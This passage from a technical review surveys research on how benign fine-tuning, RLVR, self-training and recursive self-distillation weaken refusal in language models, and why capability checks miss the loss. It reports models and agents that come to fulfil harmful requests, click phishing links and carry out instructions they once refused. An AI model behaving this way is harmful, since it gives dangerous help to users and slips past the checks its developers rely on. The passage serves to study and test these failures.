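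Springer and colleagues tested this selection method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to score answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The model averaged 1.11 before fine-tuning. Training all its weights on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the average to 1.76, while training on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data raised it to 3.70, about the same as training on bad medical advice (3.65). With LoRA, the selected examples did no more harm than random ones (1.18 for selected, 1.31 for random).

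Removing the worst examples is not enough to make fine-tuning safe, because conflict is not the whole explanation. Even the least conflicting examples badly weakened the released Llama-3.1 when Guo and colleagues tested them, and the versions with extra refusal training fared no better. With 256 extra refusals, the rate was 54.2 per cent after training on the least conflicting examples and 83.0 per cent after random ones. With 10,000, the rates were 54.6 and 63.4 per cent. Across both ranking methods and all three starting models, the rate never fell below 52 per cent.

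Conflict therefore affects how severe the loss is, but a severe loss doesn't require the most conflicting examples. Guo and colleagues at one point call the damage from the different selections comparable, which understates a gap of up to 29 points. Their test also doesn't cover training without conflict, since even the least conflicting examples in Alpaca may conflict somewhat, and a ranking made before training may not hold once training changes the weights. Filtering the data may make a candidate safer, but a developer still needs to test the candidate itself.

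### Drift towards sensitive weights

Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how training could reach the sensitive directions even when it starts out pointing away from them. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights before fine-tuning, $g$ the gradient of the new task's loss at those weights, and $t$ the training time. Early in training, the weights have moved by approximately

$$
\theta(t)-\theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g
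$$

The first term is the starting direction. The second appears because the gradient changes as the weights move, which bends the path. Even if the first term doesn't move the weights in the directions that matter for refusal, the second may. Movement in those directions then grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, or $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If the gradient conflicts with safety from the start, the damage grows with $t^2$ instead, so it begins sooner.

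This is a plausible reason for a loss that looks sudden, but Springer and colleagues tested only part of it. They did not measure the bending term, because calculating it for a whole language model takes too much compute. Instead, they measured how much the final weight changes overlapped with safety-sensitive directions in two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. When they trained all the weights, more overlap generally went with more harmful answers, except on the most conflicting Alpaca examples. The relationship was unclear with LoRA. They also describe the damage as inevitable under their conditions, yet Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on SAMSum or mathematics, against 1.11 before. Either the conditions did not hold there or the damage was too small to detect.

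In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the drift during training. They first trained a copy of the starting model on harmful answers and took the change in its weights as a "danger direction". Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved in that direction. Early in training, the drift grew from 0 to 6, while a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

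Part of that drift may have little to do with harm, because a copy trained on harmful answers also learns to answer requests directly, as does a model trained on Dolly. Still, the run shows that a good result early in training is weak evidence of how the final checkpoint will behave. A developer has to test the checkpoint that will go into service, even if an earlier one from the same run passed.

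### From recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues give the most detailed account of where the failure occurs. They place it in the last layers, at the step from recognising harm to refusing, which they call routing. They base this on measurements of weights and activations.

For the weights, they used the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect a model's answers. Take $N$ harmful prompts $x_i$ with refusals $y_i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of refusal $y_i$. Guo and colleagues estimated the matrix as

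$$
F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)
$$

A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ shifts the model's answers to these prompts by roughly $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. Each eigenvalue of $F$ measures how sensitive the answers are to changes along one direction. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, corresponds to the direction where the answers shift most. If the sharpness is ten times higher, the same small step in that direction shifts the answers ten times as much.

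They computed this separately for the different weight matrices in each layer, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions with correct answers. In the model without extra refusal training, the top direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured sensitivity for refusals but only 27.1% for science. In one of the last layers, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. So refusal depended on fewer directions than answering science questions did.

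Extra refusal training reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the final-layer matrix that writes the layer's result back into the activations. For science questions, sharpness in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning selectively makes the last part of the refusal path fragile.

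The figure of 11.2 may partly be a result of the lost refusals. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is small when the model is almost certain to refuse, and tends to grow as the refusal becomes less likely. The 100 harmful prompts also came from the refusal training data, so sharpness on them should be low after that training and rise once refusal weakens. The measurement helps locate the change but doesn't establish that sharpness caused it.

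The activations give more direct evidence. Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations after each layer, as though the model had to begin its answer there. At each layer, they subtracted the highest score for a compliance token from the highest score for a refusal token, so a positive margin favours refusal. Before benign fine-tuning, the margin became positive in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so the final margin was negative.

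To test cause and effect, they used activation patching, copying activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. They ran both models on the same harmful prompt and replaced the activation after one layer, at the position that determines the first token of the answer. Doing this after the final layer restored 96.9 per cent of the original refusal margin. The reverse swap made the original model's refusal margin negative.

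This result is less decisive than it sounds, because after the final layer the model only rescales the activation and converts it into token scores. Copying the activation at that point therefore nearly copies the first token's scores. Patches in earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative. This suggests that the computation happens in late layers, though each patch changed only one position and left the rest of the prompt's activations unchanged.

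Guo and colleagues also started the fine-tuned models' answers with an apology. For Llama with 256 extra refusals, this cut the harmful compliance rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. With 10,000 extra refusals, it cut the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuned models kept what they needed for safety. But Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that an apology also worked on a base model with no safety training, so this experiment alone can't show that the safety training survived. The quick return of refusals after training on a few safety examples is better evidence.

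If sharpness matters, training that avoids sharp regions should help. Guo and colleagues tried one such method, ASAM. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the released Qwen fulfilled 32.7 per cent of harmful requests with ASAM and 63.6 per cent with ordinary training. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 60.3 and 57.9 per cent, so the protection had disappeared. Sharpness may explain some of the early loss, but it can't be the only cause as training continues.

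The evidence for this account comes from two model families, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose safety training used SFT or DPO. DPO gave no better protection than SFT, since fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised a DPO-trained Llama from 0 to 67.0 per cent. Guo and colleagues did not test models whose safety training used other kinds of reinforcement learning. Their benign fine-tuning was always SFT, so a developer who uses RLVR or self-distillation can't assume that refusal would fail in the same place.

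### What happens to the skills

Refusal can disappear with almost no effect on skill scores. Arditi and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after removing the refusal direction from their weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
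| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

All three modified models would probably pass a capability check based on mathematics and general knowledge. Their TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, perhaps because its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. But a developer who saw a drop of one or two points would be unlikely to suspect that the model had stopped refusing most of the requests it used to refuse.

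Benign fine-tuning is less precise than this edit and can damage skills too. Guo and colleagues trained separate versions of their models on science questions, then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples. Science accuracy fell from 90.9 to 77.4 per cent for Llama and from 96.1 to 91.4 per cent for Qwen. Both drops were far smaller than the rise in harmful compliance after the same fine-tuning.

The model's ability to recognise harm can also outlast its refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar signal inside answers by inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the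 middle of an answer and examining the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly those activations separated harmful from harmless content.

To test refusal, a developer has to send the candidate model harmful requests and see whether it refuses. Asking the model which requests are harmful isn't enough, because it might label every request correctly and still fulfil the harmful ones.

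## How safety falls over repeated self-training rounds

Several research groups have trained models on their own output and tested refusal before and after. In most of these experiments the models became less safe, even though a model's own answers should be less disruptive training data than answers from another source. In the worst runs, models that had refused most of the harmful test requests fulfilled nearly all of them afterwards. One study of reinforcement learning reports almost no loss of safety, so a developer needs to know which features of a self-training loop affect safety.

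### Models that write their own tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested three systems that other researchers had already trained on self-generated tasks, and compared each with the model it started from. (They also studied agents that change only their memory, tools or workflow, which leaves the weights alone.)

In the first system, Absolute-Zero, one model both writes small coding tasks (as the proposer) and attempts them (as the solver). One such task is predicting a program's output. A Python interpreter runs each program to check that the task is valid and to find the correct answer. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks the solver can learn from. This is a form of RLVR in which people supply neither the problems nor the answers.

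Shao and colleagues tested four Absolute-Zero models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, two trained from general versions of Qwen2.5 and two from its coding versions. They used 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and more than 21,000 from SALAD-Bench. The coding models also received 160 requests for malware. Every model was less safe after self-training on every test it was given.

The general Qwen2.5 models, however, were base versions, which have had little or no safety training, so their results are weak evidence about whether refusals learned in training survive. Part of the decline may even reflect a gain in skill, because a model that answers more coherently also gives fuller answers to harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter general model gave safe answers 59.5 per cent of the time after self-training. A short course of safety training raised that to 62.75 per cent, which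 was still below its starting level, so self-training had lowered the rate by more than 3 percentage points.

AgentGen gives better evidence about trained refusals because it started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large safety-trained model. A model generates varied environments and then planning tasks within them, and developers train the agent on recorded solutions to those tasks. Shao and colleagues tested the trained agent on 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, where an agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words. The trained agent behaved safely in fewer cases than the original Llama.

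SEAgent operates a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. A second component assesses what the agent can do and sets it increasingly difficult tasks. GPT-4o judged the agent's behaviour in 140 test cases across 10 scenarios. In most risk categories, the agent set out to do unsafe things more often after self-training than before. It carried out harmful or biased instructions that it had explicitly refused before training, and it no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites.

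Shao and colleagues stress that models lost safety even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

### How quickly refusal falls

Shao and colleagues measured safety during training because comparing only the first and last versions can't show whether it fell steadily or all at once. They ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one for coding, and repeated the HarmBench test every 10 steps. The smoothed curves slope downwards throughout the run, and the researchers conclude that each stage of self-training reduces safety a little further. However, the smoothing hides how much individual readings varied, and the general model again had little safety training to lose.

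*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) shows the decline more clearly because its three models were all safety-trained and refused almost everything at the start. The paper mainly proposes a way to prevent the loss of safety, but first measures the loss without that protection. Liu, Fu and Ho trained each model for 500 steps with each of two algorithms, Absolute-Zero and EVOL-RL, using 32 examples per step.

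EVOL-RL trains a model to reason about mathematics through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes $G$ answers to the same problem, and each answer receives a score $r_i$. Training then uses the difference between that score and the average for the group:

$$
\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
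$$

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct, with scores of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

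Liu and colleagues tracked refusal using AdvBench, a set of 520 direct harmful requests. The table shows the share that each model refused before and after EVOL-RL.

| Model | Before | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22% | 72.13% |

The curves had much the same shape for both algorithms. Refusal fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, then more slowly, and levelled off at about 70 to 75 per cent. When Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for 5,000 steps, ten times the usual length, refusal fell further, to 61.24 per cent. It dropped by about 4.7 points per 100 steps over the first 500 steps and by an average of 0.3 points per 100 steps after that. A developer would therefore find most of the damage by testing early and often, but could not assume that refusal had stopped falling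 because the curve had levelled off.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. The paper gives the same end point, 69.85 per cent, for Qwen3-4B and for a separate run on the larger Gemma-2-9B, which may be a copying error. AdvBench was the only safety test. Its requests are blunt, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful the other answers were. Still, three families of small models lost about a quarter of their refusals under two algorithms, with no harmful training data.

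### The case that verifiable rewards preserve refusal

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about RLVR, using a mathematical argument and experiments. Both are relevant here because many self-training loops use verifiable rewards.

The argument treats each answer as following one of a limited number of paths. For a prompt $x$, let $g_x(r)$ be the probability that an answer on path $r$ earns the reward, and $s_x(r)$ the probability that it is safe. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, which is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new model and a reference model. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best possible solution to this problem reweights the paths of the reference model:

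$$
p^*(r\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,w_x(r)}{Z(x)}, \qquad w_x(r) = e^{\,g_x(r)/\beta}
$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths that earn the reward become more probable, and the rest shrink. The resulting change in safety has a simple limit:

$$
\left|\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s_x]\right| \le \frac{\left|\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s_x, w_x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w_x]}
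$$

When earning the reward is unrelated to being safe, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This seems true of mathematics, where right and wrong solutions are equally harmless. No answer to a request for malware can earn the mathematics reward, so every path for that request keeps the same weight.

The argument's weakness is that its formula treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the answers to mathematics problems without changing any others. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, and benign fine-tuning weakens refusal through those shared weights. The argument does show that the reward does not favour weaker refusal, but neither does SFT on mathematics, and models still lose refusals that way.

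When safety and success are related, the argument gives a second limit on how much safety can change, which depends on how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones ($\sqrt{\chi^2(p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})}$). This limit is very loose with the penalties used in the experiments. For the smaller models, $\beta$ was 0.0001, so a path that always succeeds gains $e^{10{,}000}$ times as much weight as one that always fails, and the best solution keeps almost only successful paths. If the reference model succeeds half the time, the limit is 1, which allows safety to change by 100 percentage points. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the limit is still 50 points.

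The claim therefore depends on the experiments, which compared six RLVR models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from, and two SFT models with their starting models. Some of the RLVR models came from other developers, and the rest were newly trained on mathematics with early stopping. Each model answered 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets, and the HarmBench classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT.

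The average hides a split between the models. Combining the five test sets, with each weighted by its size, gives these rates of harmful answers:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 26.0% | 28.6% |
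| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code (GRPO) | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

Both large improvements come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to most of the requests at the start. Every other RLVR model became slightly less safe. Several of these changes are small enough to be chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model's probably isn't, since its harmful answers rose from about 139 to about 196. Most of that rise came from the largest test set, where the rate went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. An acceptance check with a tolerance of 2 points would reject this model.

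RLVR still reduced safety far less than SFT in these experiments, with a rise of 4 points for the 32-billion-parameter model against 15 and 34 points for the two SFT versions. Other developers trained the SFT versions on their own data, so the training method is not the only difference. The evidence suggests that RLVR on fixed problems tends to lower the safety of a safety-trained Qwen2.5 model by a few points at most, but it doesn't show that RLVR leaves refusal intact.

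### Why the results differ

A loss of a few points is still much smaller than the 25 or so that Liu and colleagues found. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* credits the verifiable reward, but that can't fully explain the difference. Absolute-Zero also uses a reward verified by a Python interpreter, and models trained with it became less safe in both studies that tested it.

The choice of starting model explains some of the gap. Shao and colleagues and *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* both tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and found that it became less safe, though only slightly with fixed problems, so the studies hardly disagree on that model. Liu and colleagues chose models that refused 96 to 99 per cent of requests, so their refusal rates had more room to fall. The Qwen2.5 Instruct models had also had safety training, yet they lost only 1 to 4 points.

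A penalty for drifting from the original model is another possible explanation. The newly trained RLVR models had one, while the training objectives that Liu and colleagues print for EVOL-RL and Absolute-Zero don't include one. But the penalty was tiny. At $\beta = 0.0001$, one unit of KL divergence subtracts only one ten-thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. The 32-billion-parameter model had a penalty ten times as strong as the 7-billion-parameter models did, yet it lost more safety. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the penalty is useless, but it gives developers little reason to rely on one.

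Early stopping may matter more, given how much refusal fell over 500 steps and then over 5,000. The studies also used different measures. Liu and colleagues counted refusals, so a vague, unhelpful answer counts as a loss, while the HarmBench classifier counts only clearly harmful answers. Some of the 25 points may come from answers that the classifier would not have counted as harmful.

The remaining difference is in the problems themselves. In the RLVR experiments, people wrote the problems, which stayed the same throughout. In Absolute-Zero, the model writes new problems as it changes, and training rewards it for doing so. None of these studies varied this feature alone. A direct test would train one safety-trained model on fixed problems and on self-written ones, with and without the penalty, and run the same safety tests on every version. Until then, a developer who uses RLVR on a fixed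 set of problems can plan for a loss of a few points, and one whose model writes its own tasks should plan for a loss of 25 points.

### Self-distillation on a model's own safe answers

The largest losses come from self-distillation. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a loop in which each newly trained model becomes the teacher for the next update. They call the resulting loss of safety progressive misalignment.

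As in ordinary self-distillation, only the teacher sees the extra text $f$ along with the prompt $x$. The loop has two variants, which differ in who writes the answer $y$. In the on-policy variant, the student writes it:

$$
L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)
$$

In the off-policy variant, the teacher writes it, with the extra text in view:

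$$
L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)
$$

The bar over $\bar\theta$ means the teacher's weights stay fixed while the training program calculates the update. After the update, the new weights serve as both teacher and student. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated the model after every answer, so each update is in effect a very small self-training round.

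Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The main runs used 20 harmful prompts, which both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was a short fixed cue. One cue was the word "Excellent", another was an irrelevant remark about liking owls, and a third, used as a control, asked the model not to help. Adding a cue to the test requests without any training did not make the models comply more often, and sometimes made them comply less.

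The effect was measured on SORRY-Bench, whose 440 questions did not include the training prompts. Before training, Qwen3-14B complied with 31 per cent of them and Phi-4 with 26 per cent. After off-policy training with "Excellent", Qwen3-14B complied with 97 per cent after only 120 updates, and Phi-4 with 94 per cent after only 80. On-policy training with the same cue raised compliance more slowly and by less, to between 47 and 57 per cent, although Qwen3-14B reached 73 per cent with the remark about owls. The control cue did not have this effect.

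For each run, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested every epoch, excluded those in which more than 5 per cent of answers were broken text, and reported the remaining epoch with the highest harmful compliance on a smaller set of questions. The figures therefore show how far the loop can push a model before its answers become incoherent, but they are poor estimates of the loss of safety in an ordinary run. A developer who stopped at a point fixed in advance might end with a much safer model.

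These runs also differ from a self-training loop on mathematics or code because they include harmful prompts. The result is still a direct reason for caution if a developer includes such prompts on purpose, hoping to strengthen refusal by training a model on its own refusals.

### Benign prompts and friendly users

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that random benign prompts did not cause misalignment in their early trials. They then searched for benign prompts that would. For each candidate prompt, they calculated a trial update and estimated whether it would make harmful answers more likely relative to safe ones. They trained on the highest-scoring prompts, calculated new scores for the updated model, and repeated the search. The table shows SORRY-Bench compliance for each set of training prompts.

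| Training prompts | Variant | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | Off-policy | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | Off-policy | 72% | 90% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | On-policy | 14% | 75% |
| Benign, highest scores | Off-policy | 83% | 70% |
| Benign, highest scores | On-policy | 53% | 70% |
| 20 benign, lowest scores | Off-policy | 28% | 55% |
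| 20 benign, lowest scores | On-policy | 23% | 47% |

Harmless training prompts don't guarantee a safe result. But nobody would assemble the highest-scoring prompts by accident, because the scores depend on a set of harmful requests and on answers from a model that the loop had already misaligned. These runs show that such prompts exist, but not how often an ordinary dataset contains enough of them to make a model unsafe.

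The last two rows are harder to dismiss because their prompts had the lowest scores and should have been the safest choice. They were for Qwen3-14B, but Phi-4 went from 26 to 55 per cent in the off-policy run. That seems to conflict with the finding that random benign prompts do no damage, which rests on early trials the paper describes in one sentence. A developer shouldn't treat random benign prompts as safe for every model.

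Compliance on SORRY-Bench can also overstate the harm, since its judge records only whether the model complied or refused. StrongREJECT, a second test with 313 requests, scores how harmful the answer is. After off-policy training on the selected benign prompts, Qwen3-14B's score rose from about 11 to 24 per cent and Phi-4's from 4 to 21 per cent. These rises are serious but much smaller than those on SORRY-Bench. After on-policy training, Qwen3-14B's score showed no clear rise.

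A fixed cue such as "Excellent" is artificial, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried feedback from a simulated user, played by the smaller Qwen3-8B. They told it to act as either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person, to accept refusals and never to press for an answer. The training prompts were still the harmful ones. At first the user thanked Qwen3-14B for refusing, but the model's compliance on SORRY-Bench still rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent with on-policy training and 64 per cent with off-policy training.

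The on-policy user could give only positive feedback, so it would also have praised the model once it began to comply, which could have contributed to the loss of safety. This can't explain the larger off-policy loss, because there the user spoke before the model answered and only mentioned a preference for clear explanations. A company that trains a model on friendly conversations with its users can't assume the model will keep refusing harmful requests because those users mean well.

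### Amplification and model size

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the loop amplifies a small initial shift. The cue slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer. The student learns that change and becomes the next teacher, and the cue then shifts the probabilities further. In line with this, they found that the trained Qwen3-14B differed from the original mainly in the first tokens of its answers, where Qi and colleagues had located most of the effect of safety training. A cue that asks the model not to help pushes the first tokens towards refusal, so repeating it does not weaken the model's safety behaviour.

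They offer this only as a hypothesis. It doesn't yet predict which cues are dangerous, and before training all three looked harmless.

The effect grew with model size. In off-policy runs with "Excellent" on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly safer and each larger one lost more safety than the last. The 32-billion-parameter model's compliance rose by 64 points on SORRY-Bench, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 65. Larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, which would strengthen the teacher's signal. The smaller models also complied more initially, so they had less room to get worse. The trend comes from a single model family, but it gives no reason to expect larger models to be more resistant to this kind of damage.

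### What a loop adds to a single fine-tune

Two further runs separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the data. Both used the same prompts, cue and first answers as the main runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first trained the original models with plain SFT on the 20 safe answers the original teacher had written, and harmful compliance fell slightly. They then ran off-policy self-distillation with the teacher frozen in its original state, so it kept supplying the same safe answers, and harmful compliance did not rise. The models became unsafe only when the updated model also wrote the next answers.

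A developer therefore can't show that a self-training loop is safe by inspecting its first batch of data. In the self-distillation runs, a reviewer who read all 20 opening answers would have found nothing wrong with them. Before a single fine-tune, someone can read the whole dataset, filter it or add refusals to it. In a loop, most of the data don't exist until the model has changed, and Shao and colleagues note that this makes it hard to insert safety examples at the right point.

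Small losses are also easier to miss in a loop. In the first 200 steps of the runs by Liu and colleagues, refusal fell by 15 to 20 points, or about 0.75 to 1 point every 10 steps. On a test of 520 requests, that is a difference of four or five answers between checkpoints 10 steps apart, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. By step 200, the model would have stopped refusing 78 to 104 of the requests.

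## Which losses a capability check misses

Skill scores can rise while a model loses its refusals, even after very little training. Guo and colleagues measured both in the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 256 extra refusals, before and after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples. They tested skills with MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and ARC-Easy (school science questions). The table compares that run with two others that started from the released Llama and also used 100 Alpaca examples.

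| Measurement | LoRA, Llama + 256 refusals | LoRA, released Llama | All weights, released Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.5% → 67.5% | 68.6% → 68.2% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| BoolQ | 85.5% → 87.0% | 83.7% → 85.8% | 83.7% → 75.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 79.7% → 83.7% | 82.2% → 83.7% | 82.2% → 70.4% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 0% → 24.5% | 6.2% → 2.4% | 6.2% → 75.4% |

A capability check based on the three skill tests would accept the first candidate, which fulfilled about 81 of the 330 harmful requests. The second candidate had almost the same skill scores but fulfilled only about 8. A developer who saw only the skill scores could not tell which candidate was safer, and would pick the first if they chose the one with the larger gains.

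The same check would reject the third candidate, because its MMLU score fell by almost 14 points. But the developer would be rejecting it for lost knowledge, and might think that restoring the knowledge had solved the problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became less safe even when it kept most of its knowledge. Ordinary training on the 100 examples cut its MMLU score from 74.3 to 69.7 per cent. With ASAM, the training method that avoids sharp regions, the score fell only to 73.3 per cent and BoolQ rose slightly, but the model still fulfilled 32.7 per cent of the harmful requests, up from 7.3 per cent before training.

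Refusal depends on fewer directions in the weights than knowledge does, so training can damage refusal while largely sparing knowledge. The scoring method also hides this damage. Guo and colleagues ran the skill tests with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program. By default, it scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so the model doesn't write a response in which it could refuse.

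### Skill scores in self-distillation and image generation

Skill scores also did not fall in the self-distillation runs, where the loss of refusal was greatest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that the models from their main runs did not degrade on GSM8K or on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit or a required keyword. These models included the two that complied with 94 and 97 per cent of the questions in SORRY-Bench.

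The result leaves out checkpoints that gave many broken answers, so it doesn't show that skills always survive a self-training loop. But a developer would discard those checkpoints too, and a capability check would then pass the unsafe ones that remained.

Image generators can lose safety in the same way. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 11 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, on harmless captioned photographs. Each version had a different safety method meant to stop it from producing content such as nudity or violence. The researchers used the CLIP score to measure how well the images matched their prompts, and the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones, to measure image quality.

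After fine-tuning, all 11 versions matched the prompt at least as well as before, and all produced better images. Some of that improvement may come from repairing damage that the safety methods had done to the images. How much safety survived depended heavily on the safety method. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, where higher means safety held up better, the versions scored between 0.149 and 0.980 after all their weights were trained. The two lowest-scoring versions, at 0.149 and 0.159, had improved in both prompt following and image quality.

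These scores are useful for ranking the methods but don't give the size of the loss. The printed formula is

$$
R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}
$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 100. A model whose safety hasn't changed would score 0.5. One version scored 1.000 after LoRA training, although its harmfulness started at about 0.2, and even a fall to zero would give only 0.55. The published scores must therefore rest on a different calculation, and a reader can't convert them into a number of additional harmful images.

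### Refusal in every category of harm

A developer who adds harmful requests to the check can still miss a serious loss by looking only at the overall rate of fulfilled requests. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, benign fine-tuning weakened refusal most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. If the check allows the overall rate to rise by 2 percentage points, a candidate could fulfil 6 more of their 330 requests than the reference checkpoint and still pass, because the rise is only 1.8 points. If all 6 were about malware, and the reference checkpoint had refused every malware request, the candidate would fulfil 6 of the 30 malware requests, or 20 per cent.

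The categories that matter most depend on who will use the model. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose developer relies only on the original safety training. A test of school subjects would show whether the chatbot had become a better teacher, but not what it tells a student who asks about something dangerous.

### Caution in agents

An agent can do harm by clicking, sending or deleting, so testing what it says in conversation covers only part of the risk. After self-training, the computer-use agent SEAgent stopped avoiding phishing sites and carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused. A capability check for such an agent counts completed tasks. Clicking a phishing link needn't lower that count, and may even raise it if the link looks like the quickest way to finish the task.

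Shao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether SEAgent intended to do something unsafe, and fixed rules to determine whether it succeeded. A developer needs both measures because an agent with limited skill may attempt something harmful and fail. If later training improves its skills, the same attempts may succeed.

Agents can also become less safe without any change to their weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise its experience on programming tasks and use those notes later. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. A developer whose system updates both its weights and its notes would therefore have to test them together.

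*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of change in a personal assistant. The researchers gave the assistant a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances, and let it rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks. The assistant was told whether it had completed each task but got no feedback on safety, much like a self-training loop with only a capability check. The researchers then stopped the rewriting and tested the assistant on later tasks where its new habits might be unsafe.

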